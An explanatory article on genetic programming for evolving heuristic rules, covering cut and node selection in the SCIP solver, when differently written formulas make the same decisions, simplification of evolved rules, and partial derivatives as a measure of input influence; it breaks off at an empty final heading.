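# Interpreting heuristic rules evolved by genetic programming, and why repeated runs give different rules

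## How genetic programming evolves a decision rule

A heuristic is a quick decision rule that usually works well but is not guaranteed to. For example, a courier might always drive to the nearest remaining address. Heuristics are most useful when a problem has too many possible answers to check. In a factory, a scheduling heuristic determines which waiting job a free machine takes next. In vehicle routing, a heuristic determines which stretch of the current routes to change when a search for cheaper routes stops making progress. In an optimisation solver, a general-purpose program for problems with whole-number decisions, heuristics determine thousands of small choices about where to search next and which extra constraints to add.

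People have mostly written such rules by hand. This takes considerable expertise, as Tian, Mei and Zhang (2026) point out for project scheduling in *Guiding Large Language Models with Genetic Programming-Evolved Heuristic Knowledge*, and a rule that works well on one kind of problem can work poorly on another. In *Search Strategy Generation for Branch and Bound Using Genetic Programming*, Maudet and Danoy (2024) timed three handwritten rules for choosing which part of the search a solver explores next. Each rule did fairly well on two of the three problem types and lagged on the third.

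Genetic programming (GP) automates the design work by keeping a population of formulas, selecting the better ones, and recombining and mutating them at random. Each formula scores every available option, and the scores rank the options. Tian and colleagues give a small example, LFT × GRD, which multiplies an activity's latest finish time by its resource demand. Four options are open, and the first two are different ways of doing the same activity. The rule scores the four options 10 × 40 = 400, 15 × 20 = 300, 10 × 32 = 320 and 15 × 24 = 360. The scheduler picks the lowest score in this example, so it starts the second option. As the project continues and new options open up, the scheduler applies the same formula again.

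### From random formulas to a working rule

GP stores a formula as a tree, with operators such as + and × at the branching points and inputs at the leaves. An input is a measured quantity that may appear in a formula (called a "terminal" or "feature" in GP papers). The researcher chooses the inputs and operators, which determine the formulas the search can reach. Even with only seven inputs and the four arithmetic operators, Maudet and Danoy count roughly 100 billion full trees with three levels of operators.

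A run is one complete search, from a random start to the best rule found. It begins with a population of random formulas. The program builds each formula as a tree, from the top down, choosing an operator or an input at random at each point. It adds branches beneath each operator and ends a branch when it chooses an input. Some of these formulas will eventually divide by zero, so GP systems commonly use a "protected" division that returns 1 when the divisor is zero.

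Next, the program measures each formula's fitness by using it on training problems. In *Investigation of the Generalisation Ability of Genetic Programming-evolved Scheduling Rules*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use the formula to schedule jobs in a simulated factory and record how late the jobs finish, weighted by their importance. In the routing system of *DCL-GPGLS* (2026), the formula scores the links between stops whenever the search for lower-cost routes gets stuck. The system penalises the highest-scoring link and continues the search, and the lowest total route cost it finds determines the formula's fitness. In both cases, fitness reflects only the outcome. Liu, Mei and Zhang (2026), in *Genetic Programming with Behaviour-based Niching for Learning Guided Local Search*, warn that two formulas with similar fitness may still guide the search in different ways.

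The program then uses the fitness values to choose which formulas become parents, usually through tournaments. In each tournament, it draws a few formulas at random and keeps the fittest. Only their ranking matters, so one outstanding formula cannot immediately dominate the next generation, and a middling formula is still selected if the others drawn with it are weaker.

Crossover makes new formulas from two parents by picking a point in each tree and swapping the branches that start there. Suppose a machine takes the job with the lowest score first. Let PT be a job's processing time, W its importance and D the time left until it is due.

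- First parent: PT ÷ W
- Second parent: D − (W × PT)

Now swap the PT in the first parent for the branch (W × PT) in the second.

- First child: (W × PT) ÷ W
- Second child: D − PT

The first child simplifies to PT, so it puts the shortest job first. The second child is the job's slack, the time it would have to spare if the machine started it now, which is a sensible way to rank jobs. Mutation needs only one parent. It replaces a branch with a random new one, so D − PT might become D − (PT + W).

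Over the generations, trees tend to grow without getting any better, which GP researchers call bloat. Big trees take longer to compute and are more likely to fit quirks of the training problems. Subtracting a size penalty from the fitness can discourage growth, but such penalties are hard to tune, and size can come to dominate late in a run. Luke and Panait (2002), in *Fighting Bloat with Nonparametric Parsimony Pressure*, therefore proposed tournaments that consider both size and fitness without combining them into one number. In the version that Maudet and Danoy use, two trees first win ordinary tournaments on fitness, then are compared on size, and the smaller one is selected with probability 0.6.

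Selection, crossover and mutation produce a new generation, the program measures the fitness of each formula in it, and the cycle repeats. Most runs stop after a set number of generations and return the best formula.

### Integer programming and the choice of cuts

In *Interpretable Cutting Plane Selection for Mixed-Integer Linear Programming Using Genetic Programming*, Maudet, Da Cunha and Danoy (2026) apply this procedure to deciding which cuts to add in SCIP, an open-source solver for integer programming.

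Integer programming means finding the best values for a set of variables, subject to linear constraints, when some or all of the variables must be whole numbers. A solver first drops the whole-number requirement. The resulting problem, called the relaxation, is much easier to solve, and no whole-number solution can beat its best value, which therefore serves as a bound. If the relaxed solution gives a fraction for a variable that must be whole, say y = 1.5, the solver splits the problem into one subproblem with y ≤ 1 and another with y ≥ 2, and treats each in the same way. It discards any subproblem whose bound is no better than the best whole-number solution found so far. This method, called branch and bound, is exact. Solvers can also add cutting planes, or cuts, which are extra constraints that remove fractional solutions but no valid integer solution. Good cuts tighten the bounds, so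 the solver can discard subproblems sooner.

A small example of the effect is the problem of maximising x + 2y, where x and y are non-negative whole numbers and 2x + 2y ≤ 3. The relaxation gives x = 0, y = 1.5 and a value of 3. Because x + y cannot exceed 1.5, every whole-number solution also satisfies x + y ≤ 1, which the relaxed solution violates. With x + y ≤ 1 added as a cut, the relaxation gives x = 0, y = 1 and a value of 2. Both numbers are whole, so the solver finishes without branching.

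On real problems the solver may generate more than a hundred candidate cuts in one round, and it must choose which to add. Adding all of them makes every later relaxation slower to solve, and adding none lets the tree grow very large, as Turner, Koch and colleagues (2022) explain in *Adaptive Cut Selection in Mixed-Integer Linear Programming*. SCIP scores each cut with a hand-designed rule, a weighted sum of four measurements. In version 8.0 almost all the weight is on one measurement, efficacy. Deza and Khalil (2023), in *Machine Learning for Cutting Planes in Integer Programming*, give its weight as 0.9, and Turner and colleagues give it as 1.0. Two of the other measurements have a weight of 0.1 each, and the fourth has a weight of zero.

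Turner and colleagues proved that fixed weights can fail. They studied a simplified rule with two measurements and one adjustable weight, in a solver that adds one cut per round and never branches. For any finite list of weights an engineer might try, they construct an infinite family of problems that no weight on the list solves, although infinitely many other weights do. This is a worst case, and they say that nobody should expect one fixed setting to suit every problem. Still, it is a fair argument for fitting the rule to the kind of problem at hand.

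### The inputs

Maudet and colleagues let GP build formulas from the measurements that solver designers already use, plus a few facts about the problem and the stage of the search. A cut has the form α·x ≤ β, where α lists the coefficients of the variables. x_LP is the relaxed solution, x_best is the best valid solution so far, and c lists the coefficients of the objective. The violation v = α·x_LP − β is the amount by which the relaxed solution breaks the cut. In the table, ‖·‖ is the length of a vector and abs is the absolute value. The last column uses the cut x + y ≤ 1 from the tiny problem, where v = 0.5, and assumes that the solver has so far found only the solution x = 0, y = 0.

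| Input | Formula or count | Meaning | Tiny example |
|---|---|---|---|
| eff (efficacy) | v / ‖α‖ | shortest distance from x_LP to the cut | 0.35 |
| dcd (directed cutoff distance) | v / abs(α·u), with u the direction from x_LP to x_best, scaled to length 1 | distance from x_LP to the cut along the line towards x_best | 0.5 |
| nvi (normalised violation) | v / abs(β) | violation relative to the cut's right-hand side | 0.5 |
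| obp (objective parallelism) | abs(α·c) / (‖α‖ × ‖c‖) | alignment of the cut with the objective, from 0 to 1 | 0.95 |
| N_int | count | integer variables that appear in the cut | 2 |
| N_nonz | count | all variables that appear in the cut | 2 |
| d | count | depth of the current subproblem in the tree | 0 |
| n, m | counts | variables and constraints in the whole problem | 2 and 1 |

These measures are all easily computed substitutes for how close a cut comes to the exact boundary of the whole-number solutions, which is hard to measure, according to *Cutting Plane Selection with Analytic Centers and Multiregression* (2022). The directed distance also needs a valid solution to aim at. Until the solver finds one, SCIP's hand-made rule uses efficacy instead.

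The operators are +, −, ×, ÷, the exponential function and the square root. Formulas can also use a very large constant M to give one input priority over another. For example, eff × M − N_nonz ranks cuts by efficacy and breaks ties in favor of the cut with fewer variables.

### The design of the study

The seven problem classes each have 50 training problems and 50 harder test problems. Three classes are synthetic; two of these use graphs with 60–70 nodes for training and 120–140 for testing, and the third uses graphs with 15 nodes for training and 20 for testing. The other four classes come from benchmark libraries. For each of these, Maudet and colleagues took 100 problems that were solvable within 300 seconds, trained on the 50 solved fastest and tested on the rest. Across all seven classes, the test problems take on average 41 times as long to solve as the training problems.

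A run evolves a population of 64 rules over 20 generations, with tournaments of five and the same 0.6 preference for the smaller tree. Fitness is the average time SCIP needs to solve the training problems using the rule, and a problem still unsolved after 500 seconds counts as 500. If every rule is timed on every problem, one run requires 64,000 solves. For each class, the researchers made 15 runs, each starting the random number generator from a different seed. They kept only the rule with the best fitness across the 15 runs.

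A separate procedure decides how many of the ranked cuts to add. Working down from the top score, it first discards any cut that is nearly parallel to a better one (a cosine similarity above 0.9), since the two would have much the same effect. It then standardizes the gaps between neighbouring scores by subtracting the mean gap and dividing by the standard deviation. SCIP adds every cut above the last gap in the ranking whose standardized value exceeds 1, or above the largest gap if none does. This is meant to trim the tail of the ranking rather than select only a few top cuts, and in practice it gives about a tenth fewer cuts than keeping every non-parallel one. Because the procedure uses gaps, the size of the scores matters as well as their order.

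### Seven evolved rules

These are the rules that survived, one per class. The highest score wins.

| Problem class | Evolved scoring rule |
|---|---|
| Network flow (sending goods through a network whose links cost a fixed fee to open) | −(m + exp(exp(−N_int)) / eff) |
| Maximum satisfiability (making as many logical conditions true as possible) | nvi × (dcd − d) |
| Generalised independent set (picking points in a network, with conflicts between some pairs) | (d − √eff) / nvi |
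| Mixed-integer knapsack (filling a limited capacity) | exp(dcd × m) |
| Cutting stock (cutting ordered lengths from standard rolls) | (dcd − (m / dcd + obp)) × n |
| Bin packing (fitting items into as few containers as possible) | −nvi / (dcd × eff) |
| Capacitated lot-sizing (planning production batches with limited capacity) | −N_nonz / (dcd × eff) |

Take the lot-sizing rule and three invented cuts, no two of them nearly parallel.

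| Cut | N_nonz | dcd | eff | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | −4 / 0.20 = −20 |
| B | 12 | 0.8 | 0.6 | −12 / 0.48 = −25 |
| C | 6 | 0.3 | 0.2 | −6 / 0.06 = −100 |

All the scores are negative, so the best is the one nearest zero. Cut B goes deeper than cut A on both distances, but it ranks second because it involves three times as many variables. The gaps between successive scores are 5 and 75. With only two gaps, neither can be more than one standard deviation above their mean, so the selection stops at the larger one. SCIP adds A and B and leaves out C.

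The lot-sizing rule is easy to put into words: prefer deep cuts with few variables. The network-flow rule is harder to interpret. It contains an exponential inside an exponential, which nobody put there on purpose, and it is hard to tell by eye whether this nesting changes any decision. Mei, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence by Genetic Programming*, observe that evolved models tend to be easier to interpret than neural networks because they consist of symbols, but that GP researchers did not treat interpretability as an explicit aim until recently. The seven published formulas gave an average solving time about 6% below that of SCIP's default, but the fifteen runs for each class did not settle on one formula. Readers may therefore ask what each formula means and whether another run would have produced the same one.

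## What the formula says and what the rule does

The meaning of an evolved rule can be either its written formula or its behaviour, that is, the decisions it makes over a set of situations. Suppose a machine takes the waiting job with the highest score, and PT is a job's processing time. The formulas 1/PT and −PT give different numbers, but both put the shortest job first, so they always produce the same schedule. Hildebrandt and Branke (2014) give this example in *On Using Surrogates with Genetic Programming* and argue that what matters about a scheduling rule is which job gets the highest score, not the score itself.

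Two rules are equivalent if they make the same decisions in every situation considered, even if their formulas differ. Rules that agree on every situation in a sample may still disagree on one outside it. Equivalence also depends on what counts as a decision, which is less obvious than it seems.

### Changes that leave the ranking alone

Two very short proofs dispose of many apparent differences between formulas. Let s(a) and s(b) be the scores of any two options.

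- If g is strictly increasing, then s(a) > s(b) exactly when g(s(a)) > g(s(b)), so s and g(s) rank the options identically.
- If k is equal for all options, then s(a) + k > s(b) + k exactly when s(a) > s(b), so k drops out.

Taking the exponential of the scores or multiplying them by a positive number preserves their ranking, because both operations are strictly increasing. Multiplying by a negative number reverses the ranking. Squaring preserves the order of positive scores and reverses the order of negative ones. The value of k only has to be the same for all the options in a single decision. For example, the number of constraints, m, varies from problem to problem, but it is the same for all the cuts a solver compares in one round because they belong to the same problem.

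The network-flow rule from the cut-selection study ranks cuts by −(m + exp(exp(−N_int)) / eff), highest first. The term m does not affect the ranking, so the score reduces to −c / eff, where c = exp(exp(−N_int)) depends only on how many integer variables the cut contains.

| N_int | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c | 2.72 | 1.44 | 1.14 | 1.05 | 1.007 | 1.00005 |

A cut with no integer variables needs 2.72 times the efficacy of a cut with ten to get the same score. A cut with three needs about 5% more, and a cut with five needs less than 1% more. The nested exponential therefore affects only decisions that involve cuts with very few integer variables. The rule ranks all other cuts almost exactly by efficacy, which already has nearly all the weight in SCIP 8.0's handmade rule.

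The knapsack rule, exp(dcd × m), is even simpler. It ranks cuts only by their directed cutoff distance, dcd. Multiplying by m doesn't change the order because m is positive and the same for every cut, and taking the exponential doesn't change it either.

### Same ranking, different number of cuts

The formula exp(dcd × m) ranks cuts in the same order as dcd alone, but it can change how many cuts the solver adds. In the system that Maudet and colleagues built, the solver stops at an unusually large gap between neighbouring scores, and the exponential changes the sizes of those gaps.

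Here are four cuts with invented dcd values, in a problem with m = 100. No two of them are nearly parallel.

| Cut | dcd | exp(dcd × m) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 5.2 × 10²¹ |
| B | 0.45 | 3.5 × 10¹⁹ |
| C | 0.40 | 2.4 × 10¹⁷ |
| D | 0.10 | 2.2 × 10⁴ |

If the score is dcd itself, the gaps are 0.05, 0.05 and 0.30. Their mean is 0.133 and their standard deviation 0.118, so the standardised gaps are −0.71, −0.71 and 1.41. Only the last exceeds the threshold of 1, so the solver adds A, B and C.

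If the score is exp(dcd × m), the gap between A and B is about 5.1 × 10²¹, and the other two gaps are tiny by comparison. The standardised gaps are now 1.41, −0.70 and −0.71. The solver adds A and stops.

The two formulas therefore rank cuts in the same order but lead to different decisions. The exponential widens the score gaps at the top of the ranking, while −1 / eff, which the network-flow rule approaches when cuts contain many integer variables, widens them at the bottom. For example, with invented efficacies of 0.60, 0.40, 0.30 and 0.20, scoring by efficacy keeps one cut and scoring by −1 / eff keeps three.

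Adding a constant, or multiplying by a positive one, is still harmless, because standardising the gaps cancels both. So m drops out of the network-flow rule. In the knapsack rule, m is inside the exponential, where it doesn't affect the order but may greatly change the number of cuts.

How much the exponential changes the gaps depends on dcd × m. When that product is far below 1, the exponential is almost a straight line and the gaps hardly change. On the knapsack problems, Maudet and colleagues' method added 8.0 cuts per round on average, with a standard deviation of 3.6 across problems, so it cannot usually have stopped after the top cut. A variant that used its own evolved rule and kept every non-parallel cut added 7.4.

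So whether two rules make the same decision depends on the program that uses their scores. In a job shop, the machine takes one job, so only the top of the ranking matters. *Surrogate-Assisted Genetic Programming with Rank-Based Phenotypic Characterisation* (Tian, Mei and Zhang, 2026) describes a project-scheduling system in which one rule ranks the activities that could start, the scheduler shortlists the best of them, and a second rule chooses a group from the shortlist. Two rules can rank the same activity first and still produce different shortlists, so Tian and colleagues record the complete ranking. Even the complete ranking may miss some differences, because the scheduler ends the shortlist at the "knee" of the scores, where the sorted values bend most sharply, and two rules with identical rankings can have their knees in different places.

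### Comparing rules by what they do

Hildebrandt and Branke represented a rule's behaviour as a list of numbers that a computer can compare. They collected a set of decision situations, each with several waiting jobs, and ranked the jobs in each one using a good handwritten rule as a fixed reference. An evolved rule then picks a job in every situation, and the program records that job's place in the reference ranking. If the rule picks the job ranked third, the entry is 3. A rule whose entries are all 1 makes the same choices as the reference in all of these situations.

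They used these lists to guess the fitness of a new rule without simulating a factory, by copying the fitness of the already tested rule with the most similar list. For comparison, they made the same guess from the formulas, using a standard measure of how much two trees differ node by node. In a simulated job shop with ten machines, comparing behaviour gave much better predictions than comparing formulas, which in later generations predicted the order of the rules only slightly better than a random shuffle. Situations sampled from actual simulations also gave better predictions than randomly invented ones.

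This is fairly direct evidence that a formula's appearance is a poor guide to how the rule will behave. With the behavioural predictions, GP could also match the final performance of ordinary GP using up to 80% fewer simulations. Tian and colleagues, who sampled ten situations for each of their two rules, report savings of roughly 20–40%.

Hildebrandt and Branke used an even simpler test to spot duplicates. Each rule ranks 100 artificial jobs, and rules that produce the same ranking count as duplicates. After the first few generations, the program had to create around 60 extra rules per generation to replace duplicates in a population of 500, and the number later rose. The test is approximate because rules that rank these 100 jobs identically could rank other jobs differently.

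### Choosing the next subproblem

Maudet and Danoy's study, published in the AAAI conference proceedings in April 2025, is useful for trying out these ideas because it includes both the evolved formulas and detailed results. Their method, GP2S, evolves rules that choose which open subproblem, or node, SCIP explores next in branch and bound. Every problem is a minimisation problem, and SCIP explores the node with the lowest score.

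Three inputs describe the node: its depth d, its lower bound z from the relaxation, and BE, the "best estimate" of the objective value the solver can reach below the node. Three others are constant within a problem: the number of constraints m, the number of variables n, and the bound z₀ at the root of the tree. The last input is again the very large constant M.

In the first phase, Maudet and Danoy evolved one rule for each of three problem classes. Each run used a population of 50 rules over 50 generations, with average solving time on 50 training problems as fitness. They then tested each rule on 50 problems of similar size and 50 larger ones. The times below are geometric means in seconds, first for the problems of similar size and then for the larger ones.

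| Problem class | Evolved rule | Time with evolved rule | Time with SCIP's default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network flow | BE / d | 3.0 and 17.7 | 3.3 and 20.0 |
| Maximum satisfiability | m / (BE + M) | 4.5 and 8.9 | 5.8 and 10.3 |
| Generalised independent set | d / BE − d | 2.4 and 20.9 | 2.4 and 20.9 |

Across the six comparisons, the average speedup over SCIP was 11.3%. Each class had only one run, so these results cannot show whether another run would have found the same rules.

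Maudet and Danoy describe BE / d as best-estimate search, which always explores the node with the lowest BE, but dividing by depth can change which node is explored first. Suppose one node has BE = 100 and depth 10, and another has BE = 90 and depth 5. Their scores are 10 and 18, so SCIP explores the first, although its estimate is worse. The rule favours deeper nodes when BE is positive, as one would expect for a network whose objective adds up costs, and shallower nodes when BE is negative. The timings are compatible with a preference for depth. On the larger problems, the rule took 17.7 seconds, while plain best-estimate search took 18.6 and its depth-first version took 17.4. These differences are small compared with the spread across problems, so they are only weak evidence.

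In the satisfiability rule, m is constant and M keeps the divisor positive, so the node with the highest BE gets the lowest score. This is the reverse of best-estimate search. Maudet and Danoy point out that the independent-set rule also favours high estimates, which is true for nodes at equal depth whose estimates have the same sign. But when BE is much larger than d in absolute value, d / BE is close to zero and −d determines nearly all of the score, so the rule explores the deepest node first and uses BE mainly to break ties.

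### Two equivalent rules with different results

For the second phase, Maudet and Danoy used MIPLIB 2017, a public collection of diverse problems. They kept 758 problems and a reduced set of 166 on which SCIP explores more than one node within ten seconds. Each run evolved 20 rules over 20 generations on 50 problems drawn from the reduced set, with ten seconds per problem. Changing the seed also changed these 50 problems. Fitness was the optimality gap, the relative distance between the best solution found and the best remaining bound, with a huge penalty if SCIP found no solution.

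Several of the resulting formulas are simpler than they look. Seed 16 gave z + z, which ranks nodes exactly as z does. Seed 2 gave BE + z + m, which ranks them by BE + z. Seed 6 gave (BE + z) × (BE + z), which ranks nodes in the same order as seed 2's formula when BE + z is positive and in the opposite order when it is negative. For example, if two nodes have sums of −200 and −100, seed 2's rule selects the node with −200 and seed 6's rule selects the node with −100.

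Seed 20 gave ((n − m) / M) / BE. Although n, m and M are equal for all nodes, removing them would hide that the rule does opposite things on different problems. If all the estimates are positive, the rule selects the node with the highest BE when the problem has more variables than constraints. When it has more constraints than variables, (n − m) / M is negative and the rule selects the node with the lowest BE.

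The formula z + z also gives an accidental check on the experiment. One of the handwritten baselines explores the node with the lowest z first, so seed 16 should match it. The table shows how many problems each method left without a valid solution after 10, 50 and 150 seconds.

| Method | Reduced set (166 problems) | Full set (758 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest bound first: z | 51, 30, 30 | 398, 298, 304 |
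| Seed 16: z + z | 35, 30, 29 | 450, 300, 246 |
| Seed 2: BE + z + m | 35, 27, 26 | 454, 297, 254 |
| Seed 6: (BE + z) × (BE + z) | 34, 27, 25 | 392, 297, 253 |
| SCIP's default | 38, 26, 26 | 393, 289, 293 |

After ten seconds on the reduced set, the baseline has no solution for 51 problems and its equivalent has none for 35. On the full set, the baseline leaves fewer problems unsolved than its equivalent at ten seconds but more at 150. The two roughly match only at 50 seconds. Maudet and Danoy do not explain these differences. They mention that the second phase ran on either of two types of processor, but do not connect this with any difference in the results.

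The discrepancy matters because it is as large as the effects the experiment was meant to measure. After 150 seconds on the full set, the fourteen methods fall into two groups. Nine leave between 232 and 254 problems without a solution, and the other five leave between 290 and 304. SCIP's default is in the second group. Seven of the ten evolved rules are in the first, and they are the same seven that have a smaller average gap than SCIP. But z + z is in the first group and z is in the second, even though they rank the nodes in the same order, so the order alone cannot explain the split. This weakens the claim that most of the evolved rules beat SCIP on this collection, and it makes these differences weak evidence for interpreting any formula.

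### Code without effect

Longer formulas often contain parts that don't affect the output, such as a large branch multiplied by zero. GP researchers call these parts introns and the rest exons, terms borrowed from genetics. Early studies found that most code in GP populations consists of introns, according to *Node Preservation and its Effect on Crossover in Cartesian Genetic Programming* (2025).

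Introns are closely connected with bloat. Banzhaf and Bakurov (2024), in *On the Nature of the Phenotype in Tree Genetic Programming*, review two main explanations of why trees bloat. The first is that many more long formulas than short ones produce any given behaviour, so once a search stops finding improvements and drifts among formulas of equal fitness, it mostly runs into longer ones. The second is that introns protect formulas from crossover. Crossover usually makes a good formula worse, but a swap inside an intron changes nothing, so formulas with plenty of useless code are more likely to have offspring that work as well as they do.

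The obvious remedy is to simplify the formula algebraically, for example by replacing x + 0 with x and x − x with 0. In *Towards Interpretable Dispatching Rules*, Planinić, Ðurasević and Jakobović applied 21 such rewrites to evolved rules for assigning jobs to machines. Their program applied the rewrites to each rule's tree repeatedly until none matched. With a depth limit of 7, the median rule shrank only from 88 nodes to 85.5.

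A fixed list of rewrites misses many simplifications. Some methods store a + b and b + a under the same code so that the program recognises them as equal. Others use equality saturation, which applies the rewrites in every possible order, keeps all the resulting forms, and picks the simplest. *Current Challenges of Symbolic Regression* (2025) describes both approaches.

Algebraic simplification can also change a formula's value, because protected division returns 1 when the divisor is zero. Planinić and colleagues replace (X × Y) / Y with X and present their rewrites as leaving the behaviour unchanged, but when Y is zero, the original expression returns 1 and the simplified one returns X.

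This case can easily come up. One of their inputs, SL, measures a job's slack and equals zero once the job has no time to spare. Let w be the job's weight. For urgent jobs, (w × SL) / SL returns 1 whatever the weight, so an urgent job with weight 0.9 ties with one of weight 0.2. After the rewrite, the scores are 0.9 and 0.2. (Replacing X / X with 1 is safe, precisely because protected division returns 1 at zero.)

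The same problem affects one of the GP2S rules. Seed 14 gave z × ((d / z) / z) × (BE − n), which simplifies algebraically to d × (BE − n) / z. For a node with z = 0, the long form returns 0 and the short form returns 1.

### Pruning

Planinić and colleagues shortened rules much more by allowing their behaviour to change. Their pruning procedure replaces a branch with a value that has no effect, 0 in a sum or 1 in a product, and measures the rule's fitness again. If the loss is below a chosen threshold, the procedure leaves the branch out. The next table gives medians for the rules with a depth limit of 7. The last two columns show the weighted lateness of the jobs, so lower is better.

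| Pruning threshold | Nodes | Training problems | Test problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| No simplification | 88 | 14.47 | 13.98 |
| 1% | 60.5 | 14.53 | 14.00 |
| 5% | 36.5 | 15.10 | 14.01 |
| 20% | 17 | 16.52 | 14.54 |

At the 5% threshold, pruning removes more than half of a typical rule and barely changes the test result. Planinić and colleagues conclude that the deleted branches mostly fitted quirks of the training problems. This may be right, but the procedure used the test problems to decide which deletions to accept, which biases the test results in favor of pruning. The training results are biased against it, because GP had fitted the original rules to those problems. Measuring how pruning actually affects performance would require a third set of problems.

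*Simplifying Dispatching Rules in Genetic Programming for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling* (Panda, Mei and Zhang, 2022) combines algebraic simplification with operators that take account of a rule's numerical values and behaviour.

### Extracting the part that works

Banzhaf and Bakurov avoid rewrite rules altogether. They distinguish the genotype, the tree that crossover and mutation alter, from the phenotype, the part of the tree that determines the output. In ordinary GP both are trees, and the phenotype is hidden inside the genotype. Their method finds it by comparing numbers:

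1. Compute the output of every branch, including single inputs, on every training example. GP has to do this anyway to measure fitness.
2. Measure the distance between the outputs of every pair of branches, and keep the pairs whose distance is zero to five decimal places.
3. Take the largest branch on the list and replace it with the smallest branch that has the same outputs.
4. Remove that branch and everything inside it from the list, and continue until the list is empty.

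The matching branches can be anywhere in the tree. If X + X + X appears on one side and 3 × X on the other, the method identifies them as equal without using algebraic rules. It can also replace a large branch in one step, without first removing the redundant code inside it.

An approximate version accepts pairs that are merely close. Its parameter t is a percentile. With t = 10, two branches count as equal if the distance between them is among the smallest 10% of all the distances in that tree. The same setting can therefore be used on problems with very different scales.

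Banzhaf and Bakurov tested the method on five regression datasets, where the formula predicts a number, such as the strength of concrete or the heating needs of a building. They ran GP 30 times, with 100 trees and 100 generations, under two combinations of crossover and mutation rates. They set no depth limit, so that bloat could develop, and did not feed the simplified trees back into the search.

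The exact phenotypes were two to three times smaller than the genotypes on average, and the approximate ones were 10 to 20 times smaller. The populations were also less varied than they appeared, since after 40–50 generations the 100 trees reduced to roughly 15–25 distinct approximate phenotypes.

The exact version should not change any prediction on the training data, and in about 99% of cases it did not. The exceptions came from rounding errors in large trees, mostly on one dataset. But the version is meant to be exact only on the training data. If an input x is always 0 or 1 there, x × x and x give the same output, and the method will replace one with the other. On a new example with x = 3, x × x gives 9, while x gives 3.

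Approximate simplification can lose a lot more. It improved the population's average fitness but made the best formulas worse, and those are the ones people want to read. The best formula in each generation hardly improved over the run. In one example from a dataset on concrete slump, exact simplification removed a branch multiplied by zero and left a working formula. Setting t = 2.5 gave the same result, but from t = 5 upwards the whole formula shrank to a single node, which Banzhaf and Bakurov admit is of little use.

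Closeness in value is also the wrong test for scoring rules, because a tiny change in scores can change how cuts are ranked. The earlier rule eff × M − N_nonz uses N_nonz only to break ties. If M is one million, two cuts with an efficacy of 0.4, one with 4 variables and the other with 12, score 399,996 and 399,988. Deleting N_nonz changes each score by at most about 0.003%, so comparing only the values would show almost no difference, even though both cuts now score 400,000 and the rule no longer breaks the tie.

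Requiring a simplifier to preserve a formula's exact values is too strict. It rules out shortening z + z to z, or deleting m from the network-flow rule, although neither change affects any ranking. A simplifier for scoring rules would do better to check that the decisions stay the same, including the number of cuts where the scores determine it.

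## Partial derivatives as a measure of each input's influence

An evolved rule can be hard to read even after simplification. Its partial derivatives show, for one situation at a time, which inputs matter most and whether raising an input raises or lowers the score.

A derivative is a slope, the change in a formula's value divided by a very small change in its input. When a formula has several inputs, the partial derivative is the slope for one input while the others stay fixed. The notation ∂s/∂x means the partial derivative of the score s with respect to the input x.

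The earlier project-scheduling rule LFT × GRD is a simple example. When LFT = 10 and GRD = 40, raising LFT by 1 raises the score from 400 to 440, so the slope in LFT is 40. The slope in GRD is 10.

For a curved formula, the size of the change matters. Take 1/PT, the rule that favours short jobs, at PT = 2.

| PT rises from 2 to | 3 | 2.1 | 2.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in score ÷ change in PT | −0.167 | −0.238 | −0.249 |

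As the change shrinks, the ratio approaches the partial derivative, −0.25. Calculus gives the formula for this derivative as −1/PT². Its sign shows the direction of influence, and the minus sign here means that a longer job gets a lower score.

Aldeia and de França (2024), in *Interpretability in Symbolic Regression*, call this slope the local Partial Effect. Symbolic regression is the search for a formula that predicts a measured number, often with GP. For an input that takes only whole values, the Partial Effect is the change in output from a one-unit step. They also define a global Partial Effect, which summarises an input's effect over a whole dataset. To calculate it, they set the other inputs to representative values, such as their averages, take the slope at each observed value of the chosen input, and average the absolute values so that slopes of +2 and −2 don't cancel.

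### How a program finds the slopes

Symbolic differentiation applies the rules of calculus to a formula and produces another formula, which sometimes shows that raising an input always raises, or always lowers, the output. For example, *Integrating machine learning and symbolic regression for predicting damage initiation* includes a formula for the load at which a bolted connection starts to fail. The derivative with respect to one input is a positive constant times an exponential, which is always positive, so raising that input always raises the predicted load. Two other inputs appear only as a product, so the derivative with respect to each depends on the value of the other.

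The derivative of a long formula can be much longer than the formula itself. de Franca and Aldeia (2019), in *Interaction-Transformation Evolutionary Algorithm for Symbolic Regression*, avoid this problem by restricting what the search can build. Their program, ITEA, evolves weighted sums of terms such as sin(x₁² × x₂), where a one-variable function acts on a product of powers. The derivatives of these terms all follow the same pattern, so the program can write them down directly. In a formula for the strength of concrete, predicted strength changed steeply with age for young concrete but very little for old concrete, a difference that a single importance value would have hidden.

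Automatic differentiation works with numbers instead, updating the slope at each step as it evaluates the formula. Here it finds the slope of the cut-selection rule (d − √eff) / nvi with respect to eff, at d = 1, eff = 0.25 and nvi = 0.5.

| Step | Value | Slope in eff |
|---|---|---|
| eff | 0.25 | 1 |
| √eff | 0.5 | 1 |
| d − √eff | 0.5 | −1 |
| (d − √eff) / nvi | 1 | −2 |

A variant called reverse mode starts from the score and works backwards, which gives the slopes with respect to all inputs in one pass. According to Kucherenko and Iooss (2014) in *Derivative based global sensitivity measures*, this takes at most four to six times as much computation as evaluating the formula once, however many inputs there are. For a formula with ten inputs, any of these methods is fast.

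When a rule contains max or min, the slope in an input can be zero even though the input matters, and at some points it is undefined. In max(PT, D), D is the time left until a job is due. With PT = 5 and D = 8, the slope in D is 1 and the slope in PT is 0. A small rise in PT leaves the score unchanged, but a rise of more than 3 increases it, so a zero slope doesn't prove that an input is irrelevant. When PT and D are both 8, raising PT raises the score, but lowering PT leaves it unchanged. The slope in PT is therefore undefined at that point, and software returns a value by convention. De Franca and Aldeia found that if-then-else also made derivatives harder to automate for formulas from a rival program.

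Protected division is worse because its value jumps when the denominator reaches zero. The rule BE / d from Maudet and Danoy, with BE = 100, gives a score of 100 at depth 1. Its slope in d there is −100, so reducing the depth by one should raise the score by about 100. At depth 0, however, protected division returns 1, so the score falls by 99. This does no harm in practice, since the root is the only node at depth 0 and has no competitors. But an automatic differentiation program that follows the protected branch would report a slope of 0 there for both BE and depth, as if neither had any influence.

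### Slopes in different units

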